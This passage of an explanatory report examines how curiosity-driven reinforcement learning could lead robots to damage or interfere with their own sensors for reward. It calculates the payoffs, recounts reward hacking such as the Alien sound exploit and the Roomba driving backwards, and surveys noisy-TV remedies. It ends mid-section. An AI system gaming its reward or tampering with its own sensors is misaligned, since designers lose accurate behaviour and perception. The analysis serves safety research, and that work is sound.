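# Unpredictable behaviour in robots that learn without a set task, and the risks for driving and healthcare

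## What is a robot learning when nobody sets it a task?

In *See, Hear, Explore*, Dean, Tulsiani and Gupta (2020) warned that a robot that learns without a set task may pick up behaviour that is hard to predict. They gave the example of a robot that learns to damage its own sensors because the damage produces new combinations of sight and sound. They wrote that such unpredictability makes safety hard to ensure, which would have consequences in autonomous driving and healthcare.

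The warning concerns unsupervised reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a machine scores its own experience and nobody sets it a task. The three researchers had tried their method only on simulated agents, in Atari video games and in a photorealistic computer model of an apartment. Their longer-term goal was to use it on physical robots.

### The parts of a learning robot

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error in which an agent learns to choose actions that bring it more of a numerical reward. For example, the makers of a one-armed household robot might want it to load a dishwasher. The agent is the program that controls the robot. Many times a second, it receives an observation, such as a camera image, the angles of the arm's joints and the sound from a microphone. It responds with an action, which is a command to the motors. The policy is the learned rule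 that turns observations into actions. In current systems, it is usually a neural network whose numerical settings change during training. The agent receives a reward after each action. The makers might give one point for every plate that ends up in the rack and take away ten for every plate that breaks.

At first the arm flails. Now and then a movement happens to bring a plate into the rack, a point follows, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that movements of that sort become more likely. The quantity that training tries to make as large as possible is the sum of all rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give it in its standard form, which in slightly shorter notation is

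$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible outcomes under that policy. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. Dean and colleagues used 0.99. At that value, a point is worth 1 if it arrives at once, about 0.37 after 100 steps, and almost nothing after 1,000. How long 100 steps last depends on the robot. At 50 decisions a second, a common rate for walking robots, they last two seconds.

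Training pushes the policy towards higher values of $r_t$, whatever that number measures. The formula itself has no term for plates, safety or what the makers intended. Unsupervised RL changes where $r_t$ comes from.

### Why leave the task out?

The points for plates are a task reward, also called an extrinsic reward, which people define for a particular job. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own experience, for instance from how badly it predicted what it would sense next. In unsupervised RL, the agent learns from intrinsic reward alone, at least in a first phase. The rest of the learning system can stay the same.

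Researchers have two main reasons for doing this, and the more practical one is that good task rewards are hard to write. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the dilemma. If the dishwasher robot earns a point only for a plate in the rack, it may flail for a very long time before it earns anything, and until then it has nothing to learn from. If it also earns something for moving its hand towards a plate, it learns faster, but it may learn only to hover near plates. Earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. So designers write a reward, train a policy, watch what it does, revise the reward and repeat, which is slow and error-prone even for experts. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (Cui, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a legged robot's reward often has to balance speed or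 accuracy at the task against robustness and energy use, with a separate weight for each term.

Language models now write many of these reward functions, often with better scores than human-written ones, but a robot can score well and still behave badly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated assistive robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch and did well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. On a set of simulated humanoid tasks, two of the researchers rated the behaviour by eye and found all nine of the high-scoring walking and crawling policies unnatural. They then wrote simple scripts that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place, and these earned comparable scores. Two raters are very few, but the scripts are separate evidence that a high score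 doesn't require natural movement. Reward functions for self-driving cars have similar problems. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to published ones and found flaws in nearly all of them.

This complicates the 2020 warning a little, because task rewards, like unsupervised RL, can produce behaviour that designers never imagined. But a task reward at least gives designers something to compare the behaviour with. A robot that crushes an arm while scratching it has plainly gone wrong, but a robot rewarded for surprise is doing what it was trained to do when it behaves surprisingly.

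The other reason is that a robot can reuse what it learns without a task. Xie and colleagues note that an agent trained on one elaborate task reward can seldom handle a different task. The dishwasher robot would therefore have to start nearly from scratch on the laundry. If it had first spent a long time learning how its arm moves and how objects slide, tip and fall, it could use that practice for both jobs.

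*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in simulation, comparing 24 intrinsic rewards. The agents first explored without a task and built a world model, a learned model that predicts what the agent will sense after an action. The researchers then used that model to work out a policy for a given task before the agent had practised it. On 25 body-control tasks in which the agent received the state of its joints directly, many of the methods did as well on average as an agent trained on the task. In Craftax, a survival game of gathering and crafting that the agent saw only as images, the best method reached 51% of the task-trained agent's performance. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) similarly let agents in simple grid worlds practise on goals they set themselves, which improved both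 their first attempts at unfamiliar tasks and their later training on them. Learning without a task therefore helps with later tasks, but the benefit shrinks as the environment becomes more complex, and a kitchen is much more complex than Craftax.

### Three kinds of intrinsic reward

Most intrinsic rewards fall into three families. The names vary from one research group to the next and some algorithms mix the families.

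Curiosity covers any intrinsic reward for surprise, novelty, uncertainty or learning. In a common version, the agent uses a world model to predict what it will sense next, and its reward is the size of the prediction error. Suppose the household robot nudges a glass and the model predicts that the glass will slide, but it tips over and rings. The error is large, so the reward is high. After a few more glasses, the model's predictions improve, the reward falls, and the robot turns to something else. The method of Dean and colleagues, which rewards unfamiliar pairings of image and sound, is also a form of curiosity. Some curious agents fixate on random input because it never becomes predictable, which is known as the noisy-TV problem.

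Skill discovery produces a set of behaviours chosen only to be distinguishable from one another. Before each stretch of practice, the training program draws a number (from 1 to 100 in the work of Cui and colleagues) and passes it to the policy. A second network predicts the number from the resulting movement, and the policy's reward rises with the probability this network gives to the correct number. Number 12 might come to produce a twist of the wrist, and number 40 a sweep across the table. No person decides which movement goes with which number, and the reward does not depend on whether any of the movements is useful.

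Coverage rewards encourage the agent to reach situations it has seldom been in. One way to do this is to compare the present situation with the most similar ones in the agent's memory and give a higher reward the further it is from them. Keller and colleagues point out that, unlike curiosity rewards, coverage rewards continue even where the outcome is easy to predict. A household robot with a coverage reward would keep opening drawers long after its world model could predict how they move, as long as some arrangement of open and shut drawers was still new.

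### From practice to use

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) set the length of the usual two training stages in *URLB*, a benchmark for comparing these methods. In pretraining, the agent trains for up to 2 million steps on intrinsic reward alone. In fine-tuning, it starts from the pretrained network and trains for 100,000 steps on a task reward. The benchmark has twelve tasks for three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and a robot arm. None of the eight methods they tried in 2021 could solve the benchmark.

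Some newer systems can skip the fine-tuning. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) pretrained a policy for a humanoid robot with an extra input, a list of numbers that selects a behaviour. During pretraining, the system also learns to translate a reward function, a target pose or a recorded movement into such a list. When an operator later specifies a task, the system computes the matching list and the robot carries out the task without further training. Other systems combine the two kinds of reward. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (Rho, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used skill discovery to help a four-legged robot find ways past obstacles. The training process itself adjusted how much to explore, and a real robot leapt across a gap using the resulting policy.

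These robots had no set task, but they were less free than the word "unsupervised" suggests, because the researchers still constrained how they moved. Li and colleagues used recordings of human motion to keep the humanoid's movements close to a person's, and they penalised undesirable behaviour such as pushing a joint to its limit, which can damage the hardware. Cui and colleagues added six penalties to their skill reward, including one for collisions and one for high torque, the turning force at the joints. The 2020 warning applies most directly to robots that follow only their intrinsic reward, which neither of these systems does.

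After training, a robot can run with a frozen policy, which no longer changes, or with continued learning, in which it keeps adjusting its policy from what happens to it. In *P-BFM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid controller for 192 million simulated steps, which took about 10 hours on eight graphics processors. They then froze every parameter and ran the controller on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid with a depth camera. At 50 steps a second, a single real robot would have needed about 44 days of uninterrupted movement to gather as much experience, and it would have fallen many times.

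Pretraining takes place in simulation, fine-tuning usually does too, and hardware is introduced at the end. The risk differs between stages, because a simulated robot that learns to smash its camera does no physical damage. But many simulators don't model camera breakage, so the robot may be unable to learn this behaviour in simulation. The simulation then gives no indication of what the same reward would teach a robot whose camera can break.

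A physical robot running a frozen policy cannot learn during operation that wrecking a sensor increases its reward, because rewards no longer change the policy. It can still repeat bad behaviour it learned in simulation. Its actions also still depend on what it senses, so it can respond badly to an observation unlike any in its training.

The warning applies literally when a robot keeps learning on hardware. If the intrinsic reward is still switched on, the robot continues to seek novelty with real sensors and possibly with people in reach. If only a task reward remains, the robot still tries unfamiliar actions but is no longer rewarded for novelty itself. Dean and colleagues singled out exploration during training as the part whose safety most needed further study. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping even the later adaptation to difficult poses inside the simulator.

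### A curious robot dog

Physical robots were learning from intrinsic reward before any of these systems existed. In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004) put an AIBO, Sony's dog-shaped robot, on a baby's playmat with one toy it could bite and one it could bash. The robot could turn its head, bash with a leg and crouch to bite. Its sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something in front of it was swinging. Its reward was learning progress, meaning how much its predictions had recently improved in situations of the same kind. About once a second it chose the action with the most expected progress, though typically one choice in five was random. It looked only one action ahead, so it did not use the discounted sum.

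In the run the researchers describe in detail, the robot began with random movements and then spent most of its time looking around. It then started biting and bashing, mostly at empty air. Later it aimed at the toys, but without matching the action to the toy. Finally, though nobody had programmed it to, it went through periods of biting the toy it could bite and bashing the one it could bash, sometimes 30 times as often as a robot acting at random.

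Repeated runs all moved from simple activities to more complex ones, but no two were exactly alike. The number of phases varied slightly, and some came in a different order. The researchers had not yet collected statistics on this, so it is only an observation. Even with a handful of movements and two toys, they could predict the general direction of the robot's development but not its exact course. The stakes were low, since a small robot dog on a playmat could do little harm.

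As of 2026, researchers use unsupervised RL to pretrain movement controllers for four-legged and humanoid robots. *I-BFM* (2026) extends this to humanoids that carry, push and kick objects. Researchers also use unsupervised RL to build general-purpose world models, and Keller and colleagues did this entirely in simulation.

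## Why might a curious robot damage its own sensors?

Dean and colleagues warned that a robot using their method, See, Hear, Explore, might learn to damage its own sensors. Whether the robot would be rewarded for the damage depends on how the method calculates reward. Its formulas can be used to estimate the reward a robot would get with a broken microphone or camera.

### Matching images with sounds

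The method was a response to the noisy-TV problem. Dean and colleagues gave the example of a button that plays one of three sounds at random, which an agent rewarded for prediction error could keep pressing forever. They replaced the prediction with an easier task, judging whether a given image and a given sound can occur together. An agent that has heard all three sounds at the button could learn that they all belong there, and would then stop earning a reward for pressing it.

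At every step, the program condenses what the agent senses into two lists of 512 numbers, $v$ and $s$. A neural network with fixed, random settings produces $v$ from the last four video frames. The list $s$ describes the strength of different frequencies in a short sound clip, which lasts a fifteenth of a second in the Atari games. A second network, the discriminator, takes both lists and outputs a number $D(v,s)$ between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means the image and the sound probably come from the same moment.

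The discriminator learns from true pairs and from mismatched pairs that the program makes itself. The program divides the agent's experience into stretches of 128 steps. For each step it makes a random choice with even odds: either it shows the discriminator the image with its true sound $s$, or it keeps the image and substitutes a sound $s'$ from a random moment in the same stretch. Training then adjusts the discriminator to reduce a number called the loss:

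$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\log D(v,s) & \text{for a true pair} \\ -w\,\log\bigl(1-D(v,s')\bigr) & \text{for a mismatched pair} \end{cases} \qquad w = \frac{\lVert s-s'\rVert}{\text{average of } \lVert s-s'\rVert}$$

The logarithm is the natural one. A true pair adds little to the loss when $D$ is close to 1, and a mismatched pair adds little when $D$ is close to 0. The weight $w$ compares the difference between the two sounds with the average difference across the training batch. The loss includes it to handle stretches where the sound hardly changes. If a refrigerator hums throughout, $w$ is close to zero. The substitute sound then fits the image as well as the true one, so the loss should not penalise the discriminator for accepting it.

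The agent's reward uses only the true pairs:

$$r = -\log D(v,s)$$

If the discriminator classifies a true pair as matching with complete certainty, $D$ is 1 and the agent's reward is zero. The reward is about 0.69 when $D$ is 0.5 and about 2.3 when $D$ is 0.1. It is therefore high when the discriminator wrongly classifies a real combination of sight and sound as a mismatch, which Dean and colleagues treated as a sign that the combination is new. The policy receives only the images, because the researchers withheld the sound to make comparison with image-only methods easier. Sound therefore affects the agent's reward, but the agent cannot react to it.

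### Results in games and an apartment

Dean and colleagues trained agents on 12 Atari games for 200 million frames each, with three runs per method. The agents never received the game score, which the researchers used only to judge how well the agents explored. See, Hear, Explore scored higher than a reward for prediction error in 8 of the 12 games, and higher than a reward for disagreement among several prediction models in 9. In Gravitar, which is known to be hard to explore, it made good progress while the other two methods barely improved. No method succeeded in the time available on the other hard-exploration games they tried.

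The simulated apartment had 211 positions, and the agent could turn left, turn right or step forward. One sound clip played from a fixed place, and the simulator calculated how it would sound from wherever the agent stood. Over three runs from different starting points, See, Hear, Explore reached every position about three times faster than the reward for prediction error. It was about as fast as random network distillation, an established novelty reward, but it visited the least-visited positions about eight times as often as the next-best method. Adding sound to the competing methods did not significantly improve them, so the advantage did not come simply from the extra sense.

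The researchers ran each method only three times, and their test worlds were unusually tidy. They left out games with background music, such as Road Runner, and games with no sound. One reviewer of the paper by Dean and colleagues pointed out that old Atari games can repeat a sound effect exactly, which makes a new sound easy to recognise. Another noted that in realistic settings the source of a sound is often out of view, so image and sound are hard to match even when nothing is wrong.

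See, Hear, Explore tested its method by adding random noise to both lists of numbers in three games. The method kept roughly the same scores, while the reward for prediction error did significantly worse in two of the games. But that noise was present all the time, whatever the agent did, so the test differs from sensor damage, where the agent's own action starts the noise.

### What the paper claimed about damage

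The warning is a few sentences long and appears in the "Broader Impact" section. Its only example of unpredictable behaviour is that a robot "using our algorithm might learn to damage sensors to create novel associations".

Dean and colleagues suggested this damage as a possibility. They reported no agent that had done it and did not calculate how much reward it would earn. They said more generally that unpredictable behaviour is hard to make safe in driving and healthcare, but not that a car or a medical robot would damage its sensors. The same section of their paper lists autonomous driving among the likely benefits, since cars already combine several kinds of sensor to perceive near and far objects.

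### What a broken sensor would pay

The estimates below are this report's own. They come from applying the published formulas to an imaginary household robot, and no experiment has confirmed them.

Suppose the robot knocks its microphone against a table and breaks it. The robot then sees a running tap but records silence, a combination that was not in the discriminator's training data. If $D$ drops to 0.01, the robot receives a reward of 4.6 per step. The discriminator updates only after a stretch of experience, so this could continue for as many as 128 steps and add up to over 300 in discounted reward. The reward could also be very small, because a neural network's output on unfamiliar input is hard to predict, and a robot that often works in quiet rooms has already recorded plenty of silence.

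Either way, the burst of reward fades. Once every sound in a stretch is silence, the substitute sounds are identical to the true ones and $w$ is zero. The mismatched pairs then have no effect on training, and the true pairs push $D$ towards 1. (If every microphone in the batch were dead, the formula for $w$ would divide zero by zero, so the program would need a safeguard.) Silence becomes the normal match for every image, and the reward falls towards zero. The same would happen if the microphone produced a steady buzz instead of silence.

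A crackling microphone is different. Suppose a loose connection produces noise that changes from moment to moment and has nothing to do with what the camera sees. Exchanging one crackle for another then leaves no trace that the discriminator could learn to detect. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out the best that any discriminator can do. If a given input turns up with probability $p$ among the true examples and $q$ among the false ones, the best output is

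$$D^* = \frac{p}{p+q}$$

With crackling, $p$ and $q$ are equal, so the discriminator's best output is 0.5 and the reward is about 0.69 at every step. Further training cannot lower the reward, because the discriminator has nothing left to learn. The weight $w$ raises the reward slightly for unusual crackles and lowers it slightly for common ones, and the average is 0.69 or just below.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward adds up to 100 times its value per step. The crackling microphone therefore yields a total of about 69. An intact robot whose discriminator has reached $D = 0.95$ receives about 0.05 per step, or about 5 in total. The 0.95 is an assumption, and the table shows that the comparison depends heavily on it.

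| $D$ with intact sensors | Reward per step | Discounted total | Crackling microphone pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 120 | 0.6 times as much |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 69 | the same |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 22 | 3 times as much |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 5 | 14 times as much |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 69 times as much |

When the robot is new to a home, it would get less reward from damaging its sensors than from ordinary exploration. As the discriminator learns which sounds go with which sights, the reward from exploring shrinks, but the reward from crackling stays at 0.69. The incentive to damage its sensors is therefore strongest when the robot has spent a long time in the same few rooms. Moving it somewhere unfamiliar would weaken the incentive for a while.

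The ratio between rewards matters more than their totals. Dean and colleagues built on code from *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), whose training method divides each reward by a running estimate of how much the discounted reward totals vary. This enlarges the rewards again if they all become small, so a robot in a familiar home would not stop responding to them just because they had shrunk.

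Damage to the camera has a less obvious effect, because the program makes its mismatched pairs by exchanging sounds and never images. If the lens is broken or covered, every image is black and the discriminator can use only the sound. But the true and substitute sounds come from the same stretch, so the sound alone cannot reveal which is which. As long as the sounds keep changing, $D$ settles near 0.5. A blinded robot in a noisy kitchen would therefore continue to receive a reward of about 0.69 per step, whereas a deaf one would soon receive almost none. Pressing the lens against a wall would have the same effect as breaking the camera.

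This suggests that the 2020 warning should be worded slightly differently. New associations explain the initial burst of reward, but the reward lasts because there is no association between sight and sound.

A similar problem affects the button with three sounds. If the robot spends a fraction $f$ of a stretch of time pressing it, the same fraction of the substitute sounds will be button sounds. Ignoring the weight, the best discriminator output at the button is $1/(1+f)$, and the reward is $\log(1+f)$. A robot that presses the button 5% of the time earns only about 0.05 per press, which fits the researchers' argument that the reward should disappear. But a robot that does nothing except press the button earns about 0.69 per press. So the method resists random sounds that the agent meets occasionally, but is much less effective once the agent has started to concentrate on them.

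### What the robot would need to find the trick

Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that an agent has already tried, so a robot would have to damage a sensor by accident before it could learn that doing so brings a high reward. The apartment agent could not do this because it could only turn and step forward. A robot arm with a microphone on its wrist might damage the microphone while banging objects together. The damage would also have to be of the right kind, because a dead microphone would give only a temporary burst of reward.

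The robot would then have to connect the reward with the action that caused it, which usually takes many repetitions. Burda and colleagues typically ran 128 copies of an environment at once, so a simulated agent could repeat a rewarded accident many times. A physical robot that breaks its microphone can't repeat the accident until somebody repairs it. Until then, the crackling produces the same reward whatever the robot does, so the reward doesn't favour any action. The accident might change the policy a little, but a single event gives the robot very little to learn from.

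A robot can learn to interfere with its sensors much more easily if it can undo and repeat the interference than if the damage is permanent. It could hold its hand over the camera lens, rub the microphone against a rough surface or tug at a loose cable, and compare the reward with and without the interference many times in an afternoon. Some of these habits would eventually wear out the sensor, even though the reward never depended on permanent damage. Robots that shared one policy could also learn from permanent damage by combining their experience, and each would need to break only one microphone.

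A robot can also usually get the same reward more easily than by damaging its sensors. A radio playing in the next room produces sounds that the robot cannot match to anything in view, and staying within earshot earns it about as much reward as a broken microphone would. Burda and colleagues identified the general problem in 2018: an agent that controls a source of randomness can reward itself without making any progress. Damaging a sensor is one way to get such a source.

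Curiosity can discourage some kinds of self-harm. Burda and colleagues found that their agents avoided dying in video games, because death sent them back to the start, which they had already seen many times. A robot that wrecked its motors would likewise lose access to anything new. This protection does not extend to the robot's sensors, because a robot with a crackling microphone can still reach new things.

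### The trick in Alien

Among the tests, the Atari game Alien produced the behaviour closest to that in the warning. The agent discovered that passing quickly from one side of the screen to the other set off a slightly late sound. The delay made it hard for the discriminator to align the sound with the image. According to Dean and colleagues, the agent learned to repeat this move continuously. Its average final score was 108, compared with 359 for an agent rewarded for prediction error. An agent that received both rewards reached 593, so adding another kind of curiosity seems to have made up for the weakness, at least in this game.

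Space Invaders and Beam Rider also have sounds that are hard to match with the picture, but those sounds play at fixed intervals whatever the agent does. The researchers found that the discriminator performed poorly and the agent had little incentive to explore further. In Alien, the agent could trigger the hard-to-match sound itself, and it did so repeatedly. A robot that can disturb its microphone at will would be like the Alien agent. After permanent damage, it would be more like the Space Invaders agent, because it would receive the reward whatever it did and have no reason to choose one action over another.

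The agent in Alien shows that a learning agent can find a combination of sight and sound that stays hard to match, and that it will repeat the action that produces this combination at the expense of everything else. Sensor damage would require both of these steps and a third, a physical action that spoils the sensor, which was impossible in all of the games. The agent in Alien did not tamper with its senses, because the sound was a normal part of the game and the program recorded it correctly.

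Reviewers had anticipated part of this problem. One reviewer of the paper by Dean and colleagues argued that the trouble with background sounds was a version of the noisy-TV problem, also called the couch-potato problem. This particularly concerned the reviewer because the longer-term plan was to use physical robots, whose surroundings always contain some randomness. The reviewer also asked what had happened in Alien. After the researchers replied, the reviewer accepted that the method might avoid some cases of the problem but wanted the paper to explain which ones remained. In its acceptance note, the conference also told Dean and colleagues to discuss the problem and the environments in which their method would fail.

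The published paper describes the failures in the games but does not connect them with its warning about sensors. Dean presented the work to a wider audience in a 2021 article, which leaves out the warning about damaged sensors. In it, Dean lists Alien as a separate failure from the games with background sounds and looks forward to agents that explore the real world.

### Has a physical robot done it?

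Searches of research papers, news reports and the wider web in December 2026 found no physical robot that had damaged its own sensors out of curiosity. A related case appears in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of systems that met their stated objective without doing what their designers intended. A hobbyist connected a neural network to a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, rewarding it for speed and penalising it for setting off its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. The Roomba had a task reward and its sensors stayed intact, but it learned to get more reward by keeping its sensors from detecting collisions.

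The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that the behaviour is unlikely. Few physical robots have been rewarded for mismatches between their senses and also been able to reach and damage the sensors involved. An engineer who found a broken microphone after a day of training might also blame ordinary wear.

The physical robot most like the one in the warning is probably CAVER, which explores by hitting things and listening. In *CAVER*, Macesanu, Folefack and colleagues (2025) gave a Franka robot arm a spring-driven metal rod. Closing the gripper loads and then releases the spring, making the rod tap the object, and a microphone near the camera records the sound. The robot explored tabletops with objects from a kitchen, a garage and a playroom, averaging about 53 seconds per tap. It learned to predict the sound of an object from its appearance with fewer taps than a robot that chose its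 targets at random.

CAVER's curiosity consists of a fixed rule. For each point $x$ that it could hit, the program calculates

$$U(x) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{S}} d(x, p)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of points the robot has already hit and $d$ measures how different two points look. The robot hits the point with the highest $U$, which is the one that looks least like anything it has tried. It also takes the objects in turn, so that it samples each of them before returning to one it has already hit.

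This design removes the incentive that See, Hear, Explore creates. The robot chooses targets by appearance alone, so a strange sound does not make it more likely to hit the same spot again. The researchers used synthetic data to set the relation between appearance and sound in advance, so a crackling microphone could not change it during exploration. The crackling would still corrupt the robot's records, which Macesanu and colleagues acknowledge have no protection against background noise.

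CAVER also cannot learn to hit harder, because the thickness of its spring, 2 millimetres, fixes the force of each blow, and the program evens out the loudness of the recordings before comparing them. The researchers found no measurable decline in the tool's performance after 1,800 taps. This is evidence about this design, and does not show how a robot would behave if it learned its own movements from a reward for surprising sounds.

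*Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a physical Shadow Dexterous Hand that could control its force and was trained to press a foam block with a force sensor attached. In one version of the task, the hand had to press with more than 5 newtons, about the weight of half a litre of water. In the version for fragile objects, the attempt ended with a negative reward if the impact exceeded 3 newtons. When the intrinsic reward was for surprise about movement in general, the hand kept exploring its own complicated dynamics and struggled to learn even the simple task. When the intrinsic reward was for surprise linked to the force penalty, the hand learned both tasks and handled the fragile version more consistently than it did with the alternatives. The choice of what counted as surprising therefore affected how gently the hand behaved,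 although a task reward and a penalty also guided it.

Researchers have since applied curiosity to touch, which exposes the sensors more because they have to make contact to work. In *Touch-based Curiosity for Sparse-Reward Tasks*, Rajeswar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to predict how each object it saw would feel, and rewarded it when the actual contact felt different. The method is similar to See, Hear, Explore, with touch in place of sound. A damaged fingertip sensor with erratic readings could keep producing such differences, much as a crackling microphone does. *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* (2026) rewards a robot for seeking contact whose effects on its touch sensors it cannot yet predict. In its tests, which were also simulated, the robot learned to grasp and handle objects without a task reward during exploration.

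*A conceptual framework for learning to listen by reward* (2026) reports that RL has received much less attention in audio than in computer vision. It proposes agents that continually search for new sources of sound, and its first implementation is a proof of concept. Such an agent would have a reason to leave a familiar radio behind, but it could still be misled by a microphone that produced convincing new sounds of its own.

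## Do other kinds of curiosity reward an agent for spoiling its own input?

Dean and colleagues' method rewards a robot more the worse sight and sound match, so a crackling microphone can earn reward indefinitely. Most curious agents use other rewards. Some of these also reward noise indefinitely, while others soon stop rewarding it. A reward for avoiding surprise favours a dead sensor over a noisy one.

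To compare them, suppose a fault in the household robot's camera turns every pixel in every frame into a random number from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and no frame helps to predict the next. The best prediction is the average, 0. The robot's world model has to learn this, so suppose it predicts the average of the $n$ noisy frames it has seen. The amounts below are for a single pixel except where noted. They follow from the formulas, and nobody has measured them on a robot.

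### What the robot earns from noise

The simplest curiosity reward is the squared prediction error:

$$r = (o - \hat{o})^2$$

Here $o$ is the pixel's value and $\hat{o}$ is the prediction. With the faulty camera, the average reward is $1 + 1/n$. The $1/n$ comes from estimating the average from a limited number of frames, and it shrinks with practice. The 1 is the variance of the noise, which training cannot remove. Burda and colleagues stated the general rule for a reward of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what happened. When the model is perfect, the expected reward still equals the entropy of the noise, a measure of its randomness. For this camera the entropy is 1.42.

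Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, designed a reward to avoid the problem. They listed four causes of prediction error: too little data, real randomness, a model too limited for the job, and training that fails to find the best model. Only a shortage of data tells an agent where to explore. Random network distillation (RND) therefore replaces the prediction of the future with a question that has a fixed answer. One neural network, $f$, has random settings that never change, and it turns each image into a list of numbers. Another network, $\hat{f}$, trains to produce the same list, and the reward is its error:

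$$r = \lVert \hat{f}(o) - f(o) \rVert^2$$

The same image always has the same answer, so the answer contains no randomness. But the faulty camera almost never produces the same image twice, so the reward disappears only if $\hat{f}$ learns to handle noisy frames it has never seen. In the simplest case, both networks are linear and $\hat{f}$ fits every past frame exactly. For an image of 84 by 84 pixels, $\hat{f}$ then has 7,056 unknown weights, and each frame settles one of them. The average reward falls in a straight line and reaches zero after 7,056 frames, or a little over two minutes at 50 frames a second. Real networks are not linear, and *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that how fast the reward falls depends on how the network happens to train, so no general figure exists.

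Ensemble disagreement uses several world models, each trained on a different sample of the robot's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

$$r = \operatorname{Var}_i\,[\hat{o}_i]$$

If each model has seen $n$ noisy frames of its own, this variance is $1/n$. As $n$ grows, the models' predictions converge on the same average, so the disagreement between them disappears even though each model still predicts every frame incorrectly.

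Learning progress is the drop in error between an older version of the world model and a newer one:

$$r = e_{\text{old}} - e_{\text{new}}$$

One more noisy frame reduces the expected error from $1 + 1/n$ to $1 + 1/(n+1)$, so the reward is $1/(n(n+1))$. This reward adds up to 1 over an unlimited number of frames. The disagreement reward adds up to about 7.5 over the first thousand frames and about 14 over the first million.

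This calculation tests both versions of the model on fresh frames. A method that needs less computation measures the error on one frame, trains on that frame, and measures the error on it again. The model then almost always seems to improve, because training has just moved its prediction towards that frame. If each training step moves the prediction a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the latest frame, the average reward settles at $2\alpha$ and stays there, which is 0.02 for $\alpha = 0.01$.

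Surprise minimisation reverses the sign. Its best-known form is SMiRL, short for surprise-minimising reinforcement learning, which suits tasks such as staying upright in an unstable world. The reward is

$$r = \log p(o)$$

where $p$ is a bell curve fitted to what the agent has observed so far. The faulty camera gives about −1.42. A working camera whose pixels vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 gives −0.21. A dead camera, which always shows black, makes the fitted curve so narrow that the reward would grow without limit, so the program has to set a minimum width. If the minimum standard deviation is 0.01, the reward is 3.69. A robot trained this way would lose reward from a noisy camera but gain a great deal by covering the lens.

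| Intrinsic reward | Noisy camera after 100 frames | Noisy camera after 10,000 frames | Dead camera in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0 |
| RND (linear case, starting at 1) | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Learning progress, fresh frames | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0 |
| Learning progress, same frame, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
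| Surprise minimisation (SMiRL) | −1.43 | −1.42 | 3.69 |

The rows use different units, so each reward can be compared only with what the same reward gives when the camera works. In a familiar room, a robot rewarded for prediction error earns close to zero with a working camera and far more with a noisy one. Even a reward of 0.02 might attract a robot that has little left to learn, because many training programs enlarge rewards that have become small.

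### The television in the maze

Researchers have known about this weakness for decades. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both prediction error and learning progress as rewards in 1991. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the trouble with random environments soon became clear, and learning progress was the first proposed solution. The AIBO robot dog on its playmat used a form of learning progress.

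Burda and colleagues had seen no sign of the television problem in their video games, so they turned the thought experiment into a real test in a simulated 3D maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received one point for reaching it. An agent with only this task reward never found the goal. Agents that also received a reward for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

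One of the two versions they tested made its predictions from image features that helped to identify the agent's last action, which was meant to filter out anything the agent could not affect. A television with a remote control gets past this filter because the agent's action does affect the screen. The filter would also let through changes that a robot caused in its camera image by rubbing the lens or tugging at the cable.

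Burda and colleagues also warned that this can happen even when the world isn't random. A weak learning algorithm, a model that is too simple, or missing information can make ordinary events look as unpredictable as random ones. A robot with an intact camera and a poor world model could therefore get stuck watching running water or moving leaves.

### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Ensemble methods have performed fairly well. In three simulated grid tasks with a noisy television, *CIG* (2026) found that methods without an ensemble fell to almost no successes, while its own ensemble method and an older one kept succeeding throughout training. Running several world models takes more computing power, however, and most newer remedies are designed to use fewer.

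Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to learning progress. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, trains a separate network, $g$, to estimate the error that the previous version of the world model would have made. The reward is

$$r = g(o_t, a_t) - \log e_{\text{new}}$$

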